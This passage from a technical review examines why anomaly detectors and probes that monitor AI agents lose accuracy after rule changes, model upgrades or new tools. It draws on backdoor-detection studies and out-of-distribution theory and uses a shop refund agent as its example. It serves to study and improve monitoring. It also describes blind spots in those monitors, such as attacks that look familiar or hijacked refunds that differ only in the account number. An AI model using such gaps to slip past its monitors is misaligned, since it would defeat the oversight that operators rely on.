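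Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. Moving exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. The largest model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no change beyond that variation. Their figures show a much larger response to real changes than to rewording, although they conclude that monitors react about as strongly to both. Rewording is still a practical problem because an owner who tidies up a policy can accidentally change some verdicts. Even adding version numbers and review notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, though part of this may be variation between runs.

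*Jev-Guard* (2026) contains the closest test to the shop's refund limit. It edits specific rules without training the model further. The edits change the correct label for 30 agent actions and leave it the same for 30 others. The model labels each action "compliant" or "violation" and gives a separate safety verdict. Its label was correct both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 changed cases. When the limit on keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the label missed all six new violations. The safety verdict caught all six, but it also marked six permitted cases of 14-day storage as unsafe. These results show that numerical limits can cause errors, but six cases per type of rule are too few to show how often.

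None of these experiments fitted a detector to traces under one rule and then tested it under another. Such a detector's loss in performance depends on how many sessions change label, as in the refund example. A shop could estimate this loss by relabelling stored traces under the new rule.

Combining the two kinds of detector can bring the problem back. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which lightweight statistical models first pick out unusual sessions. A slower reasoning stage then checks those sessions for problems, including departures from the agent's instructions. This saves money, but if the first stage does not take the policy into account, a tighter refund limit will not make a £300 refund look unusual, and the session will never reach the stage that could recognise the violation.

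## New model versions

If the shop moves its agent to a newer language model, the tickets, tools and refund limit stay the same, and the customer with the cracked kettle still gets her £42. But the agent may take different steps to issue the refund. In the invented example below, the new model looks up the order a second time to confirm the delivery date. It then sends a refund request in a format that the tool rejects with a 60-character error message, and tries again.

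| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | read_ticket, lookup_order, issue_refund | read_ticket, lookup_order, lookup_order, issue_refund (rejected), issue_refund |
| Number of calls | 3 | 5 |
| Immediate repeats | 0 | 2 |
| Distinct pairs of consecutive calls | 2 | 4 |
| Mean length of tool outputs | 120 characters | 102 characters |
| Duration | 6 seconds | 15 seconds |

Tool coverage is still 100% and the session is as harmless as before, but most of the detector's inputs have changed. If the detector treats repeated lookups as slightly suspicious, every careful session with the new model gets a higher anomaly score. Dang's Praetor would block the second lookup if no training session had contained two in a row.

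Real agents differ in similar ways. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 traces from agents running on six language models, with tasks from the same benchmark. The traces differed between models in layout, verbosity and the format of tool interactions. Some models also used different tool names or aliases for the same behaviour, so the researchers converted all traces to a common format before labelling them.

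Few studies measure how such differences affect a detector. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, eight test drift only in a limited form, for example with unseen tasks or unseen types of anomaly, and three don't test it. Sanna tests a change of model most directly, but compares models from different providers and leaves the effect of successive updates to future work.

### Six models and 36 pairs

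Sanna collected 1,198 traces from agents running on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. The agents worked on 100 tasks in web research, data analysis, coding and multi-step reasoning. Each model contributed 100 harmless traces and 100 with simulated backdoor attacks, except DeepSeek, which contributed 99 of each.

For each of six models, Sanna trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on 51 features from each of 160 traces, then tested it on traces from all six models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% across the six pairs where the training and test models were the same and 49.2% across the 30 pairs where they differed, compared with 50% for guessing.

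Detectors tested on the same model they were trained on had accuracies from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4. The best result on a different model was 54.0%, for a detector trained on GPT-OSS 120B and tested on GPT-5.1. Sanna suggests that this reflects behaviour shared by models from the same provider, OpenAI. But the study describes test sets of 40 traces, where 54% is less than two correct answers more than guessing would give. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 54.0%, so some test sets may have been larger than described. Even with 200 traces, 54% would be well within the range of chance.

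The results across models are closer to 50% than random guessing would produce. If 30 detectors had guessed at random on 40 traces each, the best would typically have scored about 65%, or about 57% with 200 traces. More likely, each detector gave almost every trace from an unfamiliar model the same label. Half of the test traces were backdoored, so a detector that flags all of them or none of them scores 50%.

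At the shop, one detector would send every session to a reviewer and the other would send none. Both failures could be purely threshold failures, but Sanna reports only accuracy for the cross-model pairs, and accuracy at a fixed threshold can't distinguish threshold failures from ranking failures.

### Timing and order

Sanna attributes the gap mainly to timing. The study compared features by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the six models. A value near zero means the feature stays much the same whichever model drives the agent.

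| Category | Features | Stable (below 0.2) | Unstable (0.8 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequence | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Tool use | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Data flow | 14 | 4 | 2 |

A detector that relies on an unstable feature, such as step duration, can classify every session the same way after a model change. In a hypothetical example, a step with the old model takes 2.0 seconds on average in harmless sessions and 2.3 seconds in backdoored ones, so a decision tree learns to split them at 2.15 seconds. With a slower model, the averages rise to 6.0 and 6.3 seconds. The attack still adds 0.3 seconds, but every session is now above the cut-off, so the tree flags them all. With a faster model, every session may be below the cut-off, in which case the tree flags none.

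The sequence of calls can vary less because the task partly fixes it. The shop's agent needs the order number from the ticket before it can look up the order, and it needs the order before it can judge the refund. A new model can add checks and retries, but it can't reverse those steps.

Differences in timing between models may explain why detectors fail on a new model, but the evidence is incomplete. Sanna infers the role of timing from the variation between models and does not report results for a detector trained without the timing features. Three of the eight unstable features are unrelated to timing, including the two that vary most, the number of sensitive keywords and the spread of output sizes. A timing feature was the best single sign of a backdoor only for Grok. The best sign was the complexity of the data flow for GPT-5.1 and the variety of tools used for Claude. A detector could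 therefore fail on a new model that runs at the same speed as the old one, because the old sign of an attack no longer applies.

A feature that is stable across models isn't necessarily useful. Sanna lists four features with a coefficient of variation of 0.000 across six models, including the total number of data dependencies between steps. Such features may hardly vary at all, in which case they can't separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. Sanna acknowledges that the stable sequence features are too weak to detect backdoors on their own.

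In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested a detector based largely on the order of calls. It separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 1.000 on six of nine models left out of training. But the same order of calls also appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions in tests with 13 models. Leong describes the result on left-out models as exploratory and concludes that the pattern can't serve as a detector by itself.

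Some of the variation in timing may come from hardware and networks rather than the language models. Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different providers, so each model ran on different hardware with its own network delays and server load. Sanna notes that the experiment can't separate these effects from the models' own behaviour. A provider can change its hardware without changing the model, so a detector that relies on timing could fail after an unannounced hardware upgrade.

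The high accuracy on familiar models may also partly reflect how the attacks were simulated. The best single feature for each model separated the average harmless trace from the average backdoored one by only 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations. If all 51 features reached 0.33 and were independent and normally distributed, an ideal detector would be right about 88% of the time. The actual detectors averaged 92.7%, and the one for Llama 4 made no errors. The forests must therefore have used something other than differences in averages, such as combinations of features or unusual values. These could be real signs of a backdoor or artefacts of the simulation. If they are artefacts, real attacks might be harder to detect even without a change of model.

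### Model identity as an input

Sanna also trained detectors on traces from all six models together and compared four designs.

| Design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on one model, tested on that model | 92.7% |
| Trained on one model, tested on the others | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the six single-model detectors | 62.8% |
| One detector trained on all six models | 89.8% |
| The same, with the model's identity as a 52nd feature | 90.6% |

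The vote does poorly because five of the six detectors were never trained on the behaviour of the model being monitored. Sanna recommends the last design, which the study calls model-aware detection. Knowing which model is running should help in principle, because the detector can learn that four seconds per step is slow for one model and normal for another.

However, the model's identity raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, or about two traces if the combined test set had 240. Nearly all of the improvement over 49.2% came from adding training data from every model. The other 51 features differ so much between models that the forest could probably distinguish the models without being given their identity.

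Both combined detectors were tested only on models that were in their training data. Sanna reports a gap of zero between same-model and cross-model accuracy for both, but this follows from the test's design. The 90.6% is therefore an estimate for an owner who runs several known models. It doesn't measure how well the detector will work when the shop first switches to a new one.

When the shop switches to a new model, the model identity feature would have a value that never occurred in training, as happens with a call to an unknown tool. The shop would first need labelled traces from the new model. Sanna recommends at least 100 before deployment and used 200 per model in the experiments, half of them backdoored. Harmless sessions accumulate quickly, but attacks on a new model are rare at first, so the shop would probably have to stage them. It also has to know which model produced each trace,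 which can be hard when a service automatically routes requests between models.

The model-aware detector's performance also varied between models. It made no errors on Llama 4, but its precision of 79.6% and recall of 85% on GPT-5.1 imply that it flagged about 22% of harmless traces. Across the six models, the published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. They also imply an accuracy of about 93%, which is slightly inconsistent with the study's figure of 90.6%. In Sanna's example of 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored, the detector would catch 93 of the backdoored sessions and raise about 703 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alerts would be real.

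### Detectors trained on several models

Training a detector on data from more models may help it work on a model it was not trained on. *OpenClawBench* tests this for execution errors, such as ignoring an error message or changing a file before resolving an ambiguity. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the open language model Gemma 3 12B to detect these errors. Its F1 score was 0.729, compared with 0.427 for GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning. They report that the detector kept its advantage when they left one of the six models, gpt-oss-20B, out of the training data.

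This is a much better result than Sanna's detectors achieved on unfamiliar models, but any of several differences between the studies could explain it. The OpenClawBench detector learned from five other models, whereas each of Sanna's single-model detectors learned from one. It also had far more traces, in the common format that removed many differences between models, and it used text rather than timing. The errors it was tested on arose naturally and involved no attacker. Testing on only one left-out model also doesn't show how much results vary between models.

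The comparison still suggests a simple precaution for when the new model formats its arguments or reports its steps differently. The shop can convert the traces to the old format before scoring them. This removes differences in layout, but not extra lookups or retries.

A monitor that hasn't been fine-tuned needs no traces from the new model, but its threshold can be poor from the start. On OpenClawBench, language models without fine-tuning flagged 42% to 50% of traces, although only 14.8% were labelled anomalous. The fine-tuned detector flagged 18.2%.

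The type of detector can matter as much as the change itself. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested detectors that use records from the operating system's kernel, the part that controls access to files, memory and the network. The test replaced both the language model and the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Across five categories of attack, the average AUROC was 0.998 for a detector built on the large language model Qwen3-80B, 0.842 for one based on decision trees and 0.662 for a third, TabPFN. TabPFN ranked sessions perfectly in one category and worse than chance in two others. Because the model and scaffold changed together, the test doesn't show which change made detection harder.

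### From one software version to the next

Researchers have tested anomaly detectors on logs from successive versions of the same software. In *EvLog*, Huo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran 22 workloads on two releases of Spark, a system for processing large datasets, and introduced faults such as stopped processes and lost network connections. They trained detectors on logs from fault-free periods in the earlier release (2.4.0), then tested whether the detectors could pick out the individual log lines that pointed to a fault in the later one (3.0.3).

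The upgrade changed about a quarter of the code's logging statements. Most of these changes affected rare messages, so about 91% of log lines stayed the same. The table shows the results for detectors trained on Spark 2.

| Detector | Precision, Spark 2 | Recall, Spark 2 | Precision, Spark 3 | Recall, Spark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGAN | 79.8% | 94.3% | 1.6% | 94.3% |
| LogSed | 84.2% | 91.4% | 1.3% | 91.7% |
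| DeepLog | 86.2% | 95.2% | 1.7% | 94.7% |
| LogAnomaly | 93.1% | 93.9% | 2.0% | 92.3% |
| EvLog | 97.0% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 70.0% |

The four older detectors found almost as many faults as before, but at least 98% of their alerts were false. They compare each line with the lines they predict will come next. A reworded line never matches, so they flag it as an anomaly.

A modest change had such a large effect on precision because anomalies are rare, making up only about 0.15% of the Spark 3 lines. If the test set has the same share, LogAnomaly's precision and recall imply that its FPR rose from roughly 0.01% to 7%, close to the share of new or reworded lines. On Hadoop, another data-processing system, an upgrade made about 3% of lines new, and LogAnomaly's implied FPR was about 2.4%. But anomalous lines were ten times as common as in Spark 3, so its precision fell only to 38.9%.

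EvLog avoids most of these false alarms by representing each line as a vector based on its meaning and grouping similar lines, so a reworded message stays near the old one. EvLog kept its precision on Spark 3 but missed 30% of the anomalous lines, compared with 2.6% on Spark 2.

Part of that loss may come from the threshold. Huo and colleagues describe EvLog as ready for a new version without further training, but they used a more tolerant threshold for the tests across versions. Such a threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. An owner would need a way to choose the threshold before having labelled logs from the new release.

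In a separate test, artificial changes in order affected EvLog less than artificial changes in wording. Altering 30% of the messages lowered its F1 score to 0.42, while altering 30% of the sequences left it at 0.86. This agrees with Sanna's finding that sequence features are steadier, at least for a detector built to tolerate changes in order.

The parallel with agents is only partial. A Spark upgrade changes the messages themselves. A new language model changes which calls the agent makes, the arguments it passes and how it reasons, but the shop's tools still return the same kinds of text. The step from Spark 2.4 to 3.0 was also a major release, and a minor model update may change much less. Praetor is the agent detector most like the four older detectors, because it treats every unfamiliar sequence as an anomaly.

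### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text also have to cope with new models, and researchers can test them on many models because text is easy to generate. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on HC3, a collection of questions and answers from several fields, to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones. They then tested the detectors on 200 answers from each of five open models whose output was not in the training data.

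One detector, built on the language encoder RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on the five unfamiliar models, compared with 0.999 on ChatGPT's answers. Some detectors did much worse when the questions came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. The one built on DeBERTa, a similar encoder, scored 0.499 to 0.607. Baidya and colleagues conclude that changing domains is the main obstacle and that changing models within a domain is usually manageable.

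Their other results limit this conclusion. On ELI5, a third detector, ELECTRA, still scored between 0.910 and 0.968. DeBERTa scored 0.876 there when Mistral 7B wrote the AI answers, so the new domain can't fully explain why it scored near chance on answers from the other five models.

Simpler classifiers degraded more when the model changed. Baidya and colleagues turned each text into a vector and trained a classifier on answers from Llama 2 13B. Its AUROC was 0.992 on that model and 0.818 on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from the same developer. The two models also differ in size, but they are closer to successive versions than any pair in Sanna's study. A change of domain lowered the AUROC of the vector-based classifiers by less than 0.03 on average. DeBERTa, by contrast, was affected more by a change of domain than by a change of model.

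A new model doesn't necessarily cause fewer problems because its outputs are similar to the old one's. Baidya and colleagues measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal representation. In all six correlations, greater distance went with a smaller loss, although only one was statistically significant. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest losses. The shop therefore shouldn't skip testing just because the new model's sessions look much like the old ones.

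For detectors of AI-written text, a new model changes only the AI-written class, while human texts stay the same. When the shop changes models, harmless sessions change as well as hijacked ones, so its detector can raise many more false alarms.

### Classifiers of internal activations

Some monitors use the language model's activations instead of the trace. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it will monitor. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned weight and add the results.

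Such a probe depends more on a particular model than a trace detector does. If the new model has a different number of activations, the probe's weights can't be applied to it. Even if the number is the same, the fifth activation in one model has no particular relation to the fifth in another, unless developers derived both from the same base model. The owner therefore normally has to refit the probe when the model changes.

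Refitting a detector requires labelled examples, which don't yet exist for a new model. *Value Probes* (2026) describes a workaround for probes used in safety testing, in which developers run transcripts from an older or smaller model through the new model, record the new activations and reuse the existing labels. Because the transcripts show only the earlier model's behaviour, the probe has no examples of any different failures the new model may have.

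Refitting also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy, as Fomin's uneven results with different language models showed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained on the deployed model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only user inputs, not the model's behaviour, and the tests used the same model throughout. The tests are still relevant to new model versions because they varied the length of the input, and a new version can lengthen an agent's sessions.

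Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens (pieces of words). A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones, because a harmful request barely changes an average over so much harmless text. A probe that uses the highest scores in the prompt missed none of the attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. A prompt that long is likely to contain some harmless passage that scores highly.

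The probe selected for further tests averages its scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. How a detector combines its scores for an agent's steps also matters when a new model takes more steps. Taking the highest score raises false alarms in longer sessions, as with AlignmentCheck, but averaging can hide a single bad step.

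## Out-of-distribution detection and its limits for agent logs

A behavioural anomaly detector scores every trace, including traces unlike anything in its training data. When the shop's agent handles its first warranty claim, the detector returns a score as usual, without any warning that the score may be unreliable. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag such traces by using a second detector to estimate whether they differ from the training data. The owner can then treat the first detector's scores for flagged traces with caution.

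Such a warning would be most useful for unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to the model, because the owner already knows about a tool or rule that they changed themselves.

### Five scores for unfamiliarity

Most OOD methods reuse a neural network that developers have already trained to sort inputs into classes. The network turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features e(x), and then turns the features into one logit f_k(x) for each class k. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

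p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

For the shop's detector, the classes would be "harmless" and "harmful". In the table below, a high score always means an unfamiliar input, so some scores have the opposite sign from the original papers.

| Score | Formula | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k(x) | The network hesitates between its classes |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) | The network finds little evidence for any class, so all logits are low |
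| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (e(x) − μ_c) S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ | The features are far from the centre of every class, relative to their usual spread |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, where x′ is the training input with the kth closest features | Few training inputs have similar features |
| Likelihood under a generative model | −log p_θ(x) | A model of the training data would rarely produce this input |

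Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c, S is the covariance matrix of the features, and p_θ is a model that assigns a probability or density to each possible input.

Maximum softmax probability and the energy score can give different results for the same traces. A trace with logits of 14 and 10 and a trace with logits of 4 and 0 both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.98. Their energies are −14.0 and −4.0, so the second trace counts as less familiar only under the energy score.

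### The wrong-question argument

The first four scores in the table depend on a network that learned only to separate its training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes them unsuitable in principle for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax probability and energy measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and the two distances measure whether the input's features are unusual. An input can come from a different population even when the network is sure of its class and its features are typical.

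Li's team trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to separate harmless refunds from hijacked ones need not learn what separates refunds from warranty claims.

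Even if the network has learned the right features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But those directions made the detector worse on other unfamiliar datasets. Finding them also required examples of the unfamiliar data, which an owner doesn't have before the change.

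Uncertainty has a different weakness, because it can also be high for familiar inputs that are ambiguous. A photograph that shows several objects may fit more than one class, and the scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A harmless agent session that closely resembles an attack could cause the same problem.

Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 image networks, uncertainty scores missed on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The miss rate was even higher for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, at more than 95% for inputs from one other dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% for inputs from another, QNLI. The SNLI figure is less concerning because SNLI poses the same task with the same labels, and the model may have judged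 many of those inputs correctly.

With only two classes, the maximum softmax probability depends only on how far the detector's logit is from zero. Suppose unknown tools raise the logit of one harmless trace from −3 to +3.5, a shift that matches the average in Abbasi and colleagues' sequence model. The verdict changes from harmless to harmful, while the maximum softmax probability rises from 0.95 to 0.97. Judged by this OOD score, the trace would look slightly more familiar than before, although the verdict is now wrong and the owner needs a warning.

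Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a collection of odd inputs. It improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.
- An extra "other" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples used to train it. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar. It failed on hamsters and mice, which looked more like the porcupines it already knew.
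- Larger networks trained on more data did better. But even for the largest, a separator trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test.
- Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's own parameters became less useful as the training set grew, because more data leaves less of that uncertainty.

A detector trained on staged anomalous sessions will probably recognise similar anomalies and little else.

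If the owner only needs to know whether to trust the first detector's score, uncertainty can be useful even when it reveals little about where a trace came from. A missing warning does no harm when that detector classifies warranty claims correctly. But uncertainty would still fail for the trace whose logit moved from −3 to +3.5, because the detector's score was wrong and highly confident.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

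A generative model avoids the problem of irrelevant classes because it models the training data directly. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a model can assign a high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs, which should have a low likelihood.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports a test of Glow, a generative model that can calculate exact densities. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a more likely image. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the difference in favour of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that applied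 a threshold to likelihood would therefore have scored the house numbers as more familiar than new photographs of the kind the model was trained on.

The same thing happened when Nalisnick and colleagues trained the model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model behaved similarly. The effect did not occur in reverse. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to pictures of animals and vehicles. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers could explain the difference by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. Roughly speaking, images with little variation can receive a high likelihood even if the model has never seen anything like them.

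The most likely input is not always a typical one. Suppose an agent looks up an order with probability 0.9 at each step and does something else with probability 0.1, independently of earlier steps. Over 60 steps, the single most likely trace consists only of lookups. Yet that trace occurs in fewer than one session in 500, and a typical session contains about six other calls. A detector based on likelihood would give the all-lookup trace the lowest suspicion score.

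Li and colleagues make a more general objection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is out of distribution depends on a ratio:

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A generative model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar data come from N(0,1) and unfamiliar data from N(2,1). A model that fits the familiar data perfectly treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, treats larger values as less familiar and reaches 0.921 because the unfamiliar data happen to lie to the right. Nobody would have a reason to choose the wrong model without knowing that.

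A density also depends on the scale used to express a quantity. A detector that models refunds in pounds can rank them differently from one that models the logarithm of the amount, although both use the same information. The ratio in Bayes' rule does not depend on the scale.

To fix this, researchers have proposed comparing the likelihoods from two models, correcting for the input's complexity, or flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. The last approach would catch the all-lookup trace. However, Li and colleagues point out that different definitions of a typical input can lead to very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

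### When unfamiliarity can be learned

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right score yet. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any method could succeed. They call the problem learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can, with enough of them, get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration.

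Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar traces can come from any pair of distributions, because some pairs overlap. A detector that flags nothing makes no errors on familiar traces, and one that flags everything makes no errors on unfamiliar ones. Learnability requires a single detector to match both results, because the right compromise depends on how common unfamiliar traces will be, and the learning algorithm isn't given that information. No detector can do this when the same trace can come from either distribution.

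Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain unlearnable even when the two populations don't overlap. This result applies to families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how varied their decisions can be. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a problem is learnable in ordinary supervised learning, but it doesn't here, because it is impossible to determine from familiar examples alone whether the gaps between them belong to the familiar population or the unfamiliar one.

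The paper also shows that the problem is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, the populations don't overlap and the family of detectors is rich enough. Agent traces up to a given length meet the first condition, but an agent with 15 tools can produce about 577 billion different sequences of ten calls, even ignoring arguments and outputs. Because the guarantee is about ever larger samples, it is of little use to an owner with a few thousand sessions. Fang and colleagues conclude that no OOD algorithm will work everywhere and that different settings need different ones.

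Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition. The strict definition, uniform learnability, requires one sample size that is sufficient for every pair of populations. The weaker one, non-uniform learnability, lets the required sample size depend on the pair. A lack of overlap between the populations is still not enough to make detection learnable in this weaker sense, but a minimum distance between them is enough.

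If every unfamiliar trace is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept any trace within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar trace, because none can be that close. It raises false alarms in parts of the familiar population that the training set doesn't cover, but these become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar population also fits within a region of limited size, one sample size works for all cases. This detector is the nearest-neighbour score from the table, with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

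Garov and Chaudhuri also show that the problem is learnable without a minimum gap if the populations don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that real data may have properties like these, which would explain why OOD methods often work reasonably well on benchmarks despite the negative theorems.

Dang's Praetor behaves much like this detector and also caused fewer harmless tasks to fail once it had more training sessions. But the assumption that a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar traces is doubtful when an attacker can shape the trace. For example, the traces of a refund to the customer and a refund to a thief may differ only in an account number.

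### Unfamiliar sessions and harmful sessions

A more basic limit, which applies even to a perfect OOD detector, is that unfamiliar behaviour is not necessarily harmful. The table gives an example from the shop for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar and harmful or harmless behaviour.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The agent refunds £42 for a cracked kettle | Text planted in a ticket makes the agent refund £42 for an undamaged kettle, using the usual three calls |
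| Unfamiliar | The agent handles its first warranty claim, with six lookups and a long repair report | The agent looks up twenty orders and emails the customers' addresses to an outsider |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector separates familiar behaviour from unfamiliar behaviour, while the agent's owner wants to separate harmless work from attacks. The detector can do both only if most attacks are unfamiliar and most harmless work is familiar. A routine change, such as a new tool or model, breaks the second condition by making harmless work unfamiliar.

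Suppose the shop runs 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its OOD detector correctly identifies every unfamiliar session. Normally, 60 of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones are unfamiliar, so the detector raises 159 alerts, 38% of them for harmful sessions. When warranty claims arrive and make up 30% of harmless sessions, it raises 3,030 alerts, 2% of them for harmful sessions. In both cases it misses the 40 harmful sessions that look familiar, and better OOD detection would not find them.

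The alerts can still be useful as warnings about the first detector. An owner who can't review 3,000 sessions by hand could pass them to a slower monitor that reads the user's request. But a verdict can be wrong without triggering an alert. When the shop changes its refund limit, for example, the first detector may mislabel a £300 refund that looks like earlier ones.

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, measured how image anomaly detectors mistake a distribution shift for an anomaly. They trained detectors only on normal images, then tested them on normal and anomalous images with a different style or quality. In one test, the digit 0 was normal and all other digits were anomalies. The detectors were trained on plain greyscale zeros and then had to recognise zeros covered in coloured patches as normal.

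Cao and colleagues compared their own method, GNL, with existing methods, including RD4AD, which was then one of the best. RD4AD learns to reconstruct the features of normal images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly, much as Advani's Trajectory Guard does for agent traces. The table gives AUROC on images like the training data, then on shifted images.

| Training images | Shift | RD4AD | GNL |
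|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products and textures (MVTec) | Brightness, contrast, blur or noise | 0.986 → 0.901 to 0.989 | 0.980 → 0.941 to 0.978 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | The same, but stronger | 0.846 → 0.588 to 0.759 | 0.823 → 0.615 to 0.779 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Coloured patches | 0.989 → 0.581 | 0.969 → 0.709 |
| Photographs (PACS) | Paintings, cartoons or sketches | 0.815 → 0.551 to 0.611 | 0.877 → 0.624 to 0.680 |

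The detectors had learned the background and style of the training images as part of what was normal, so they often gave high anomaly scores to normal images whose background or style had shifted. They also gave low scores to some anomalies that shared the training images' background or style. AUROC fell because the detectors ranked some anomalies below normal images, an error that changing the threshold alone would not fix.

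A detector trained only on normal examples can work well under one kind of shift and fail under another. RD4AD, for example, performed well under moderate changes to industrial images, and blur even raised its AUROC slightly, but coloured patches reduced it almost to chance. Because these results come from images, the figures can't be used to predict losses for agent traces.

GNL reduces the problem by training on altered copies of normal images and teaching the detector to represent each copy like its original. At test time, it also adjusts each image's features to resemble those of a normal training image. For the training step, developers must judge which alterations are harmless. Cao and colleagues left out alterations that stretch or move the image because they might turn a normal image into an anomaly. A developer who altered agent traces would have to make the same kind of judgement.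 For example, adding an extra lookup is probably safe, but changing an email's recipient is not.

Their goal is also the opposite of OOD detection's. GNL should treat a zero with coloured patches as normal, whereas an OOD detector should flag it as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues recommend choosing between the two, because making a model less sensitive to a change also makes the change harder to detect. The better the shop's anomaly detector handles warranty claims, the less suitable its features may be for noticing that warranty claims are new.

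### Names, free text and session length

Image detectors usually receive inputs of a fixed size. Agent traces contain names from an open-ended vocabulary, free text and any number of steps, and each of these makes it harder to define what counts as familiar.

Almost every trace contains something new, even if it is just an order number. A developer can replace order numbers with a placeholder so that they don't count as unfamiliar, but doing the same for bank account numbers would hide the one detail that distinguishes a customer's account from a thief's. If a detector uses a fixed list of tools, new tool names also produce inputs that its training didn't cover.

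Irrelevant features are also a problem when detectors compare free text. Detectors usually compare it using numerical vectors from a text encoder, but the largest differences between those vectors may have nothing to do with safety. For example, complaints about a kettle and a carpet may have very different vectors, while two refunds that differ only in the receiving account have almost identical ones.

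Length matters most for likelihood scores. A generative model of traces typically adds up the log-likelihoods of the steps, each given the steps before it:

log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Adding up log-probabilities over a session penalises length. Suppose every step of an ordinary session contributes −2 nats (natural-log units), a probability of about 14%. A ten-step refund then totals −20 and a 60-step warranty claim −120. A threshold of −60 would flag every such warranty claim and no such refunds, although each step is equally probable.

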